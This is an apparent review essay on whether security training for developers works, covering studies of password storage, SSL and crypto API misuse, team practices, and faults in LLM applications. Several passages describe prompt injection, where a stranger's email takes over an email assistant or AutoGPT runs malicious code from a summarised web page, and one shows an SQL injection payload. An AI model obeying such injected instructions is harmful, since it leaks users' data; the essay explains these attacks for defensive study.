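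The researchers first presented the exercise as an ordinary code review. They then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited them to look again. Many of those who had missed it now found it, so they could recognise the flaw but had not been looking for that kind of problem. But 60 of the 146 still did not find it. A reminder was not enough for them, even though this one gave a stronger hint than most by confirming that there was something to find.

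Reviewers were much better at spotting SQL injection than the negative-number flaw. Both flaws have the same cause and similar fixes, but SQL injection has a well-known attack pattern that appears in textbooks. This supports educating developers, because a reminder to look for attacks helps more if the developer knows roughly what an attack looks like. A developer who has seen instructions in an email take over a practice assistant may be quicker to see the danger in her own, although Braz and colleagues did not test this.

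### Developers who use coding assistants

All of these experiments took place before developers routinely used AI to write code. An AI assistant that stored passwords securely without being asked could make reminders unnecessary. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password task with 80 freelancers, whom they randomly divided into four groups of 20. One group received no special instruction, one had to use an AI tool of their choice, one had to store the passwords securely, and one had to do both. The 40 freelancers who weren't required to use AI were still allowed to, and 18 of them did.

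The table shows how many people in this and the earlier experiments submitted a program that hashed the passwords, before any follow-up request.

| Participants | Not told to store passwords securely | Told to store passwords securely |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2018 study | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers, 2019 study | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers, 2026 study, no instruction about AI | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
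| Freelancers, 2026 study, told to use AI | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The instruction to use AI did not help on its own, but the security instruction had a large effect whether or not freelancers were also told to use AI. The security instruction did not appear to stop freelancers from producing working code, since all 40 who received it submitted working programs, compared with 38 of the 40 who did not.

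Developers seem to overestimate how securely they would code without being asked to. Of the 40 freelancers who received the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely without it. Of the 40 who did not receive it, six stored them securely.

Yardim and colleagues also conclude that AI assistance improves security when developers have the right instructions, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the group given both instructions, all 13 people who used AI hashed the passwords, compared with only 1 of the 7 who did not. Those seven had already disregarded the instruction to use AI, so they may have read the rest of the task carelessly too. In the group given only the security instruction, who could choose whether to use AI, 9 of 11 AI users and 7 of 9 others hashed the passwords, which are nearly the same rates.

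The researchers then asked everyone who had stored the passwords in plain text to store them securely. In the two groups that had not been told about security earlier, 32 people received this request. Of these, 28 hashed the passwords, and 16 reached the 6 points that correspond to good industry practice. The group with no instructions ended with an average of 5.2 points, higher than the security group's average of 4.0 on its first attempt.

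For this task, asking afterwards worked about as well as asking in advance, but someone first had to open the database and notice that the data was stored in plain text. A vulnerability to prompt injection is harder to notice, because an assistant that obeys instructions in a stranger's email works normally until such an email arrives.

### Advice that developers ignored

Yardim and colleagues also watched 21 students do the task in a laboratory and recorded their screens. Some students did not use security advice that ChatGPT gave without being asked. One asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and adopted all of its suggestions except bcrypt, then later told the interviewer that security had not come to mind. Another had received the security instruction but still passed over ChatGPT's advice on hashing and salting while trying to get the program to work.

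Such advice is almost a pure reminder, since it arrives during the work and includes the solution. Two cases can't show how often developers ignore it, but they suggest that a developer concentrating on features may use only the parts of an assistant's answer that help with those features.

Fourteen of the 21 students said they did not trust AI suggestions about security, and eleven stressed the importance of checking the answers, but only two checked each piece of code before using it. A developer who uses an assistant may therefore have to find the flaws in a finished answer rather than come up with a safe design while writing the code. The reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment had difficulty finding such flaws even after a warning.

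Problems with software libraries also made the results worse. ChatGPT suggested bcrypt to two students who had both instructions, but they did not want to add an outside library or could not get it to load. They asked for a way to do without one, and ChatGPT produced code that used SHA-256. The code included a random salt for the student who had asked for one, but not for the student who had asked only how to hash a password. ChatGPT had produced the better solution minutes earlier, so the missing salt resulted from the student's narrower question rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

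These assistants are now old, since the students took part in 2023 and the freelancers in the first half of 2024. Newer models may hash passwords without being told to, but they may still omit other protections a program needs. The developers in Kharma and colleagues' study used GPT-5.2 and still left many weaknesses.

### Writing the reminder into the tool

If developers forget to ask for security, the coding tool could add the instruction automatically. Many coding tools accept a rules file, a text file of instructions that the tool adds to every request. A company could write "store passwords securely" there once, and the model would receive that instruction whether or not the developer remembered to include it.

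The freelancers' results make a rules file look promising, but they are indirect evidence. Yardim and colleagues gave the instruction to people, who decided what to type. Some copied it word for word, some rephrased it and some passed on only part of the task. A rules file would remove that variation, but it would not tell the developer that security was part of the job, as the instruction did. She might never read the file, and might still reject the safer code if it caused trouble.

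A general rule would probably leave many gaps. Of the 13 freelancers who received instructions and used AI, four submitted fast, unsalted hashes. Their storage was "secure" in that nobody could read the passwords directly, but an attacker could guess them with little computation. Jost and colleagues' general instruction to pay attention to security also left gaps.

More specific instructions may work better. A rule could require the model to use bcrypt or Argon2 with a random salt for each user, and to fix a library that fails to load instead of replacing it. Kharma and colleagues' prompt template took a similar approach, although their study can't separate the template's effect from the course's.

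Researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks with no rule, a general rule and a detailed rule to measure the effect on the model itself. They would then have to attack the resulting programs and test whether they work. The second test is necessary because a model could reduce vulnerabilities by producing code that does less or fails. Password storage is relatively easy to secure, since a good hash function takes little code and doesn't interfere with logging in. But an approval step in an email assistant changes how the product works, and a developer who is trying to answer customers faster may delete it.

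A detailed rules file also needs a writer who knows what to put in it. That person can copy decades of settled advice about passwords, but to write a rule for an agent that reads strangers' email, they must first know that an email can be used to attack the agent. Rules files could therefore reduce the number of developers who need security training, but the people who write the rules would need to know more.

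## Programming interfaces that developers misuse

The third premise is that programming interfaces let a willing developer apply what she has learned. Even if she knows what to do and remembers to do it, she has to work through software that other people wrote. For encryption and network code, she rightly calls a library and sets its options instead of writing her own. Researchers have tested this premise mostly on two tasks, encrypting data and checking that a program has connected to the right server. In both, they found developers who tried to protect their users and failed.

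### A check that `true` turned off

Suppose an online shop's server sends a customer's card details to a payment company over SSL, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser (newer versions are called TLS). The payment company's server first presents a certificate, a file that links the server's name to a cryptographic key and is signed by an authority that vouches for the link.

The shop's software has to check that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that the name on it matches the intended server. If it skips the name check, an attacker can use a genuine certificate for his own domain. If he can also redirect the shop's traffic to his machine, he can carry out a man-in-the-middle attack, reading the card details and passing them on to the payment company without either side noticing.

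Many programs leave these checks to libcurl, a popular library for fetching data from other servers. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar et al., 2012) describes two of its options. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` controlled the signature check and took true or false, while `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` controlled the name check and took a number. With 2, the default, libcurl compared the name on the certificate with the name of the server. With 1, it checked only that the certificate contained some name.

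The PHP library that Amazon supplied to shops for its payment service set both options to `true`. The developer evidently meant to turn on the host check, but PHP converts `true` to 1 where a function expects a number, so the line replaced a safe default with an unsafe value. The program ran without an error message.

PayPal's developers made the same mistake while fixing an older one. An earlier version of their PHP library had set both options to `FALSE`, which turned off all checking. In April 2012, PayPal released a version that set both to `TRUE`, which restored the signature check but not the name check. A reviewer who had just taken a security course would probably have approved the change, because it looks like what the course would have recommended.

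Ordinary testing could not reveal the problem. A developer tests the library by connecting to the real payment server, whose certificate has the right name, so the program behaves the same whether the value is 1 or 2. The difference appears only when a server presents a valid certificate for a different domain. Georgiev and colleagues set up such a server, with a certificate for AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us, and found that programs from well-known companies connected to it and sent it confidential data. They concluded that many of these programs had never been tested with any certificate but the correct one.

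Their advice to application developers includes always setting the security options explicitly, because defaults differ between libraries and change between versions. That is reasonable, but it would not have helped here, because Amazon's developers introduced the flaw by setting the option explicitly. A Google payment module for the same kind of online shop set only the signature option and left the name check at its default, and it was secure.

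Georgiev and colleagues also recommend testing with abnormal certificates, which seems a better thing to teach. A developer who runs that test will catch the error in any library, even if she doesn't know that cURL's hostname check must be set to 2.

### How common the mistakes are

Georgiev and colleagues describe individual programs and give no overall rate. The best early rates come from phone apps. *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (Fahl, Harbach and colleagues, 2013) reports that the same team's earlier scan of 13,500 free Android apps found 1,074 (8%) with code that accepted any certificate or any server name. That scan looked for weaknesses in code, whereas for the 2013 study the team attacked running iPhone apps. Of the 697 apps that sent SSL traffic during the tests, 98 (14%) leaked sensitive information such as passwords or bank details. These vulnerabilities were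 in deployed products, and Apple's review of every app before release had not stopped them.

The figure for encryption was much higher. In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) wrote a program to check apps against six rules, such as not building a fixed encryption key into the app. They ran it on 11,748 Android apps that used encryption functions, and 10,327 of them (88%) broke at least one rule.

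Apps most often broke the rule against using ECB, a method of encrypting data in blocks. ECB turns identical blocks into identical output, so an eavesdropper can see where the data repeats. Few developers seem to have chosen it deliberately. If a developer asked for the AES cipher by writing `AES`, the library used ECB by default. To get a better method, the developer had to know to write a longer string such as `AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding`. About three quarters of the 7,656 apps that used ECB got it from the default.

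Some of the weaknesses behind the 88% figure may not matter. Egele and colleagues mention a Google licensing library that broke a rule but was meant only to obscure its data, not to keep it secret. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) point out in *To Fix or Not to Fix* that the studies reporting misuse in 87% to 96% of such Android apps had not examined how valid or severe the findings were. But Egele and colleagues exploited a few of the weaknesses by hand. They took the fixed key from a game with at least 50 million installations and decrypted its network traffic.

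They also followed a password manager through about two years of changes. Its developer began with ECB and added two random bytes to each password, which disguised repetition only in the first block. The developer then switched to a better method but gave it a fixed starting value where it needed a random one. Later versions used random values but took them from an ordinary random number generator instead of the one meant for security. Each version improved on the last, but none was quite right. The developer didn't need a reminder. A course might have saved those two years, but so might a library with a single function for encrypting a password.

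### Documentation and copied code

Developers look up interfaces they are unsure how to use, so good documentation could teach them some of what a course would. The evidence that it does is mixed. Georgiev and colleagues note that Python's documentation warned, in a bright pink box, that one of its network modules did not check certificates, but developers of security-critical software used the module anyway.

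Egele and colleagues found that only one interface, Android's secure random number generator, had documentation that usefully discussed security. Even so, 1,629 apps gave the generator a constant starting value, which makes its output predictable. Of these apps, 1,588 broke exactly one other rule, the one against encrypting in ECB mode. Their developers probably copied the same code, since so many apps share the same two mistakes, but Egele and colleagues did not trace its source.

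Fahl and colleagues looked at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where such code circulates. Developers asked how to get rid of certificate errors, and most answers explained how to switch off the certificate check but didn't mention the danger. Those threads had more than 30,000 views, while threads about pinning, which makes the check stricter by listing exactly which certificates an app accepts, had fewer than 600.

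In a 2016 experiment, Acar and colleagues tested the effect of such sources by giving Android developers the same tasks but different reference material. According to the University of Maryland, where some of the researchers worked, developers who used Stack Overflow did worse on the security tasks than those who used Android's official documentation. But Stack Overflow was better for getting a program to work. A developer with a deadline therefore has a good reason to use it, and she would lose that advantage if she followed advice to read the official documentation instead.

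Better interfaces still need good documentation. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017) reports a controlled experiment in which Python developers from GitHub used different encryption libraries, including some designed to be simple. Simplicity helped security by removing dangerous choices, but developers still struggled with simple libraries that lacked clear documentation and example code, or that left them to work out where to store a key.

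### What developers did when someone told them

Fahl and colleagues came close to testing education directly. They had closely examined 250 Android and iPhone apps and found 82 with broken certificate checks. They emailed the 78 developers responsible, explained the danger and offered help, and 14 agreed to an interview.

Five of the 14 developers had turned off certificate checking because their test servers used certificates that no authority had signed, then forgot to turn it back on before release. Others had copied code from a forum or trusted a library that didn't check certificates by default. One had investigated the researchers' warning by capturing the app's traffic, and concluded that nothing was wrong because it was encrypted. But traffic to an attacker's server is encrypted too, and the attacker has the key. A teacher could have explained this in five minutes to this developer,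 who was already willing and able to check.

Three months later, Fahl and colleagues tested the apps again. They found that 21 were fixed, 51 were still broken, and six were no longer available. They report that 73% of developers did not fix the problem, which counts the six missing apps as unfixed. Some developers who tried to fix it had trouble. One company added a check of the server's name but still accepted certificates that anyone could have made, which made the name check worthless. The makers of a banking app needed two attempts, even though the researchers had sent them the code.

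Fahl and colleagues conclude that neither trying to educate developers about SSL nor simplifying the libraries will solve the problem. They propose that the phone's operating system should handle certificate checks, with developers changing only a few settings. Their results are slightly more favorable to education than their conclusion is. Nine of the 14 interviewed developers fixed their apps, compared with 12 of the 58 others whose apps could still be tested. The interviewed developers had volunteered, so they were probably more motivated to begin with, and they received working code as well as an explanation. Personal help may still well have made a difference, but nobody can give it to the developers of half a million apps.

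### The dispute over blame

In the 2008 paper *The Developer is the Enemy*, Glenn Wurster and Paul van Oorschot argued that application developers are unreliable allies in security because many lack the skills, and that it is unrealistic to expect all of them to become experts. They recommended concentrating on the much smaller group who write the interfaces that everyone else uses.

In *Developers are Not the Enemy!* (2016), Green and Smith argue that designers of cryptographic libraries wrongly treat developers as experts who ought to know better. They say that ordinary software engineers can't be expected to know every pitfall of cryptography, and that designers should build libraries for them instead of for other cryptographers.

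Both papers call for better interfaces, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ on what to do when a developer wants to remove a protection. If developers are the threat, the interface should refuse, or at least show a warning that they can't suppress, whereas a designer who sees them as customers should find out why they want to remove it. The certificate interviews give some support to the second approach. Developers with test servers had a legitimate need that the interface met badly, and a refusal would have sent them looking for a way around it. But there is also a case for the first approach, because some developers disabled the check at a customer's request and put all their users at risk.

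The libcurl case shows how hard it is to assign blame to one side. Amazon's and PayPal's developers could have avoided the error by reading the manual, which told them to keep the value at 2 in production. But two large companies made the same mistake with the same option, so the option is probably part of the cause. Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad". Daniel Stenberg (2012), curl's lead developer, complained on the project's mailing list that they had written this instead of sending him a patch, a suggestion or a bug report. His complaint is fair, since he could have changed the interface for everyone.

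Both positions imply that training should start with the people who write libraries and sample code, rather than with a course for every application developer. A single wrong line in Amazon's library exposed every shop that relied on it. But these people need to learn different things. Amazon's developers needed to know more about certificates, while libcurl's designers, who already understood certificates, needed to know that a busy PHP programmer would assume the option was a yes-or-no setting.

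The argument against mass education is also weaker inside a single company, because an employer with 40 developers can train all of them but can't redesign libcurl's interface.

### Faults in how applications use language models

LLM applications add new interfaces to misuse, since developers have to connect a model to documents, tools and the rest of the software. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied how well developers do this. They examined 100 open-source applications from GitHub that search a database for passages related to the user's question and add them to the model's input.

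Shao and colleagues counted a fault only if changing how the components work together could reduce it, without retraining the model or repairing a library. They read more than 3,000 issue reports, grouped the confirmed faults into 18 patterns, and then searched every application for each pattern. They found 546 faults, and 77 applications had more than three types of fault.

Most of these are integration faults, which make the product work badly but don't help an attacker. In 85 applications, the software could send more text than the model could accept, so some of the text was lost. In 83, the software didn't check the format of its input. One chatbot for PDF documents treated scanned pages as an empty file. Users of these products get wrong answers or a crash.

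Shao and colleagues list security among the consequences of only two of the 18 patterns. One, which affected eight applications, can make a new document overwrite an old one in the database. In the other, which is closer to the dangers of an email assistant, the model acts with the software's full access and nobody checks which user it is acting for. They found this in 10 of the 19 applications that could run commands on the computer.

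Shao and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, an early and very popular agent. It let the model read and write every file in its workspace, whichever user owned the file. An attacker could ask AutoGPT to summarise a web page containing malicious code, and it would run the code without any check. Shao and colleagues recommend that builders track which user made each request and give the model only that user's access, which applies the principle of least privilege to each user.

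Security faults may not be rare, even though they account for only two of the 18 patterns. Users had reported 320 of the 546 faults, and users report what they notice. An application that can open a stranger's files works normally for anyone who doesn't try to open them, as Amazon's library did. Shao and colleagues looked for further examples only of patterns they had already identified, so they could have missed kinds of security fault that nobody had reported.

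The applications also date from May 2024. Models now accept far more text and follow formats more reliably, so some of the most common integration faults are probably rarer. A better model doesn't fix the access problem, because the builder decides what the model can access.

More recent work hasn't separated the two kinds of fault much further. *LIDL* (2026) presents a method for locating faults in software that uses LLMs. It distinguishes these faults from traditional defects such as API misuse because they often come from the interaction between the code and the model. It sorts them by whether they involve the model's input and output, its tools, or the management of the system. The last group includes misconfigured keys and faulty access control, but also limits on memory and request rates, so a count of its faults would be a poor measure of how many an attacker could exploit.

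Some LLM interfaces invite the same mistakes as older interfaces. Apache CXF, a Java library for web services, included sample code that turned off certificate checks until Georgiev and colleagues reported the problem to its developers. Builders who copy OpenAI's sample code with approvals turned off face the same risk. The older Gmail connector's overly broad permission is a different problem, which training builders can't fix.

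The comparison with libcurl doesn't extend to the model itself. The libcurl option had a correct value, and using it protected developers from the attack. Shao and colleagues observe that a model accepts any text up to a certain length and has no detailed specification of what it will do with that text. No setting makes a model treat a stranger's email purely as information, so a course can't teach one, but it can teach developers about the settings around the model, such as permissions and approvals, and how to test them. A developer could test permissions by logging in as one user and asking the assistant for another user's files, which is equivalent to testing libcurl with the wrong certificate.

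## Teams, deadlines and ownership

The fourth premise is that a trained developer's team will let her apply what she learned to the product. Even a simple protection such as an approval step takes time to build, so somebody, usually a manager, has to decide that it is worth the time. Researchers can't test this with a short programming task, so they have followed teams at work for months or interviewed their members. Their accounts are detailed, but none of the researchers counted the vulnerabilities in a product before and after training.

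### A team that fixed its flaws and kept its habits

Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017), in *Can security become a routine?*, followed a software development group during and after a visit from security consultants, who tested the group's product, reported its vulnerabilities and trained the developers. The developers understood security better afterwards but did not change how they worked. They handled the reported vulnerabilities in what Poller and colleagues call a stabilization routine, while feature development went on as before. They agreed that something needed to change, but defended the organisational structure that prevented it.

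Three of the same researchers describe a very similar case. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) follows 37 people at a major software vendor for a year as they built a web dashboard for business data. *Interventions for Long Term Software Security* (Weir, Becker and colleagues, 2020) treats the two papers as separate studies, but their researchers and events overlap so much that the papers are not fully independent evidence.

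The 37 people worked in seven teams on three continents. They used Scrum, a common method in which small teams take tasks from a ranked list and complete them in short rounds called sprints. The consultants carried out a penetration test, attacking the product to find its vulnerabilities. After two months they entered 56 vulnerabilities in the developers' issue tracker and rated 24 critical. A month later, they gave 23 of the developers a three-day workshop with hacking exercises. The researchers observed the workshop, read the issue tracker and meeting minutes, and interviewed 14 team members six to ten months later.

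The developers had fixed 4% of the vulnerabilities before the workshop and fixed about 77% in the two months after it. The workshop may have prompted these fixes, or the release cycle may have determined their timing. The developers eventually fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, so the product was probably safer. But a penetration test finds only some of a product's vulnerabilities, and the developers did little to find or prevent others. One of the seven teams added a few general security questions to its checklist. Interviewees said they were more aware of security but could not name a specific change in their work.

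Managers and developers each had reasons to leave things as they were. Managers ranked work by expected business value, and customers had not asked for security. Managers also saw security as a general quality that each team should look after, and thought the training was enough to ensure that teams did. Developers received no extra time for security and expected no credit for it. One said that "if we did not do it, nobody would notice". When interviewers asked who was responsible for the product's security, another developer thought everyone was, but wasn't sure.

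The 56 reported vulnerabilities got attention because they were on a list that managers watched. Managers wanted to bring the number down, and developers worried that the fixes might endanger the release. Türpe and Poller (2017) argue in *Managing security work in scrum* that this difficulty is built into Scrum, because Scrum is designed to meet explicit requirements and security is often implicit. Some of the freelancers in the password experiments similarly said that the client should have put security in the task description.

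Researchers disagree somewhat about why the training had so little effect. Türpe and colleagues observed that the consultant was good at demonstrating attacks but rarely joined discussions about how to fix the flaws or what the teams should do differently. Weir and colleagues see this as the main reason, which would mean that a better workshop might have succeeded. Türpe and colleagues put more weight on the organisation, and the interviews seem to support them. Even if a developer had learned to design a safer feature, the plan would still have left no time for it. But no comparable group received a better workshop, so it isn't clear how much each problem contributed.

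### A security engineer inside the team

Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues (2021) report a more encouraging case in *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning*. One of the researchers, a doctoral student in computer science, worked three days a week for eight months as a software engineer at a US-based company. His team included five other software engineers and made two security products. Two months before he arrived, management had told the team to make security part of its development process. The company also offered online training in secure coding.

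At first this changed little. For three months, two engineers worked individually, outside the sprint plan, on tickets (items on the team's work list) from two published security standards. One of them, who had a background in security, told the researcher that all this effort was going in and "nothing is being done about it".

That engineer then drew up threat models, which describe who might attack a product and how, and asked the whole team to discuss them. By then, he and the researcher had found that one product used the same cryptographic keys for different customers. Someone also discovered a private key on a publicly accessible server. The security engineer proposed a meeting where everyone would score the risk of each problem, with the method the team already used to estimate workloads. Each person scores anonymously, people whose scores differ explain their reasoning, and the team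 votes again until it agrees. When one engineer tried to save time by accepting the others' score, the lead engineer insisted on an explanation.

After these meetings, engineers began to think about security in other work. Without being told to, some added checks on user input to modules they were changing. One of them knew that management didn't consider such checks a priority for forms that only support staff use, but said "it doesn't cost much". The security engineer also got the team to reconsider a risky design for a feature that an important customer had requested. The feature turned out to need less access than the design gave it.

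Larger repairs were harder to fit in. The team created 15 security tickets, approved eight and put six into a sprint plan, but new customer requests later displaced two of those six. At one planning meeting, after the team had included a few security tickets, the lead engineer suggested adding some "real tickets" too. A scanner that looked for libraries with known vulnerabilities ran automatically at first, but its findings blocked engineers from merging code, so the team turned it off by default and created a ticket to deal with the findings later.

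This team scheduled only six of its 15 tickets, while the developers Türpe and colleagues studied fixed almost all of their 56 vulnerabilities without changing their habits. Part of the difference may be that some of the 15 tickets required difficult changes to older systems. But developers also tend to make time for work their managers track, and managers in the earlier case were counting the open vulnerabilities.

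The researcher contributed to the change he was studying by finding one of the key problems and helping write demonstration attacks, which drove further discussion. The security engineer had previously reported some of the same problems without demonstrations, and his colleagues had shown no interest. A team without a visiting researcher might therefore have made less progress. The researcher also studied only one team, which made security products, and nobody measured whether those products became harder to attack.

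Tuladhar and colleagues argue that engineers learned because they applied security knowledge to their own product, which the online training had not led them to do. If so, a team building an email assistant might learn more from an hour scoring the risk that a stranger's email makes the assistant leak a customer's file than from an hour of general lectures on prompt injection. But the team would need someone who knows enough to bring up that risk.

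### Workshops without a security expert

Many teams have no security engineer. Weir and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals about how they had persuaded developers to take security seriously, then designed a programme that a facilitator without security expertise could run. The programme consisted of about six hours of workshops over three months. In the first workshop, developers played a game in which they acted as managers and chose which protections to pay for. In the second, they listed threats to their own product and ways to reduce them. Shorter monthly meetings kept their attention on security.

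Weir and colleagues tried the workshops with three organisations. The first was a company of about 50 people whose software holds sensitive management data. Its developers realised that some customers were competitors who might try to see each other's data, so they began checking permissions. They also added an automatic check for libraries with known vulnerabilities, and started studying one common type of vulnerability at a time. The second organisation, a tiny non-profit that gives young people work experience in IT, began to assess threats at the start of projects. The third was a team at a large multinational that already had good security practices. Its members said they talked about security more, but Weir and colleagues found no improvement in its product or process that they could attribute to the workshops.

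A year later, the non-profit was teaching new students to assess threats, and the 50-person company was still running its automatic check. But the company's developers had stopped their study sessions. The company's architect said the sessions kept turning up problems and the team "didn't have the bandwidth on our road map" to fix them. The sessions seem to have taught developers to find flaws in their own product, but they ended because the company hadn't set aside time for the repairs. The architect also said that customers were asking harder questions about security and would not buy without good answers, which may be one reason the company kept the automatic check.

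Weir and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their claim to have proved that their workshops can produce lasting improvements in the security of code. The lead author ran the workshops, two of the authors analysed the interviews, and the developers themselves reported the changes. Nobody tested the code, and the multinational's team did not respond to requests for interviews after a year. Weir and colleagues acknowledge that the trials can't establish whether the code became more secure. The results do suggest that a programme can change how a small team works without taking much staff time, since each organisation spent between 24 and 58 staff hours on it.

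In *Incorporating software security*, Weir, Becker and Blair (2022) aimed a later version of the workshops at the people who control the schedule, whom they call product managers. They observe that a team's enthusiasm for security may not matter if a product manager allows no time for it. The workshops encouraged developers to explain how security improvements would benefit the business. Eight organisations and 88 developers took part. The researchers found that the workshops helped teams identify security issues and raise them with product managers, especially when the team had little security expertise and its own leaders ran the sessions.

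*A Passion for Security Intervening to Help Software Developers* (2021) reports on the same trials, using a scale that covers twelve aspects of "security maturity", including the ability to assess security needs and choose suitable tools. A team could score higher on this scale and still not get the time it asks for.

### What developers of agents reported

All of these teams worked on ordinary software. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who built agents in different product teams. In interviews of about an hour, each developer discussed their product's risks, ranked five of those risks by importance, and explained what their team had done about one. The risks included attacks and data leaks, but also wrong answers, slow responses and actions that nobody could trace.

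Lee and colleagues sorted the obstacles into three groups, according to whether they limit a developer's awareness of a risk, motivation to deal with it or ability to do so. The table shows how many developers raised the main obstacles in each group.

| Group | Obstacle | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Lack of established guidance | 9 |
| Awareness | Hype about what agents can do | 8 |
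| Motivation | Engineering cost | 22 |
| Motivation | Limited ownership of the risk | 15 |
| Motivation | Lost agent performance | 12 |
| Motivation | Competing business priorities | 10 |
| Motivation | Time pressure | 9 |
| Ability | Protections that work inconsistently | 17 |
| Ability | Lack of mature protections | 13 |
| Ability | Lack of ways to assess risks | 10 |

Protecting an agent took a lot of engineering work because the protections had to cover its prompts, tools, memory and communication with other software. The work continued after release because developers had to update the protections as people found new prompt injections.

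Ownership was a problem because several teams often built parts of the same agent. One developer relied on another team's tool that had a vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team had to look for a workaround. Another developer regarded regulation as the organisation's responsibility and "not really my concern".

Protections can also make an agent less useful. One developer said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". A course on least privilege would teach this developer to limit the tools further, but it wouldn't make the product easier to sell.

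Many of the inconsistent protections relied on language models. Some teams had a second model check the first one's work, but the second model could also make mistakes. Others wrote access rules into the agent's instructions and worried that the agent would break them.

These numbers are only a rough guide to which obstacles matter most. Lee and colleagues counted the people who brought up each subject in conversation, so a developer who did not mention time pressure may still have been under it. They also counted obstacles to dealing with risks of all kinds, so the figures for security alone might differ.

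The interviews probably understate how often lack of knowledge is an obstacle. Lee and colleagues recruited 35 developers who had already worked on the risks of agents at IBM, which has an AI ethics board and its own AI governance tools. Developers who have never heard of prompt injection can't report that gap in their knowledge. People may also find it easier to blame a deadline or another team than their own lack of knowledge, and nobody checked their accounts against their products. Because all the participants worked for IBM, the results may not apply to a four-person start-up, where limited ownership is presumably less of a problem and the budget may be a bigger one.

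Even so, these developers knew about the risks but described many reasons for not addressing them. More awareness would not have removed most of those reasons.

### Obstacles that teaching could remove

Teaching could help most with the lack of guidance. One IBM developer complained that few senior colleagues were available because not many people were building agents, and another had "zero resources available". A course or an experienced colleague could help both.

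Teaching could also reduce the engineering work somewhat by showing developers which protections take little effort. For example, some IBM teams gave each tool a narrow purpose or made the agent's actions reversible, and one kept its agent from using a confidential sales database together with Google Search. Developers elsewhere could copy these ideas if they knew about them, but courses can't teach mature protections that don't exist yet.

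Teams facing deadlines and competing priorities need time set aside for security work. If a team plans every hour of a sprint around features, a trained developer can make only the changes that take almost no time, like the input checks that Tuladhar and colleagues observed. When the tool that needs repair belongs to another team, somebody must have the authority to tell that team to repair it. A developer can learn to ask for time or for a repair, as Weir, Becker and Blair intended, but a manager has to agree.

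Some managers may refuse because they are poorly informed. For *Secure Coding in Organisations*, Ryan (2024) interviewed people in the software industry about what leads organisations to take secure coding seriously. She found that senior executives often assume their software is already secure, and that many do not distinguish software security from cybersecurity in general. The managers in Türpe and colleagues' study thought training developers was enough. A short briefing could correct these beliefs.

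But a well-informed executive can still decide that security costs too much. Ryan found that good practice takes a lot of time and money, and that developers put functionality first unless management clearly makes security a priority. Security breaches, clients' expectations, regulation and greater legal obligations are among the factors likely to change executives' minds. The IBM interviews give some support for the influence of regulation and legal obligations, since 11 of the 35 developers ranked risks partly by the legal or financial consequences of breaking the rules.

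Liability may be the most promising remedy where a protection makes an agent less useful, because training and a larger budget do not resolve that conflict. A company that has to pay when its assistant leaks a customer's file may accept forty approvals a day. However, companies might do only what they need to show a regulator. Ryan found that even organisations that prioritise security may put compliance ahead of a security culture. At the company Tuladhar and colleagues studied, compliance tickets had little effect until an engineer connected security to the team's own product.

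People who build agents alone face different obstacles. The support worker who makes a help desk agent in Copilot Studio could require a login without asking a product manager for time. Her main obstacle may be a lack of security knowledge, so teaching could help more than it would in a large team. But she also has no security engineer to tell her what she has missed.

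## What guidance can and cannot fix in an LLM application

The fifth premise is that the practice a course teaches stops the attack. One short rule prevents almost all SQL injection. Nobody has found such a rule for prompt injection, although some other risks in LLM applications have one.

### A complete fix for SQL injection

Suppose a bank's website looks up a customer's balance by name. Its code takes a fixed piece of SQL, the language of database commands, and adds whatever the customer types. If she types `tom`, the database receives this command:

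`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

An attacker types `tom' OR '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after `tom` ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every customer, and the database returns all the balances.

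OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends parameterised queries. The program gives the database a command with a placeholder, `WHERE user_name = ?`, and passes the user's text separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. The developer doesn't have to recognise the attack, and more sophisticated input doesn't work either. Placeholders can't stand for table or column names, so developers should pick those from a fixed list in the code. OWASP strongly discourages the older method of escaping, which marks quotation marks in the input as ordinary text, because escaping isn't guaranteed to stop every injection.

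The rule is well suited to a course because it is short, it works in practically every programming language, and a reviewer can check it by reading the code. It still took a long time to spread. David C, who compared the two kinds of injection for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, writes that SQL injection dates from the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010. He says that a decade of breaches led to better defaults and practices, and that the flaw is now rare in websites.

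CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, which the US cybersecurity agency issued with the FBI in 2024, is less optimistic. After attacks on a file transfer product affected thousands of organisations, the agencies criticised manufacturers for still shipping products with the flaw after two decades of documentation. Both accounts can be right, because a rare flaw can do great damage in one widely used product. They also suggest that even a complete fix that is well documented and easy to teach may take decades to reach most products.

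### Why a language model has no equivalent

A database receives the command and the customer's text separately and treats them differently, but the email assistant's model receives the builder's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's email as a single sequence. It predicts what comes next from the whole sequence.

An LLM receives instructions and other text in the same sequence, with labels to show where each begins. The programming interface can hide this, because it often has separate fields for the two. Suppliers train models to give text under some labels priority over text under others. This helps, but the model learns a tendency, whereas a database follows a fixed rule.

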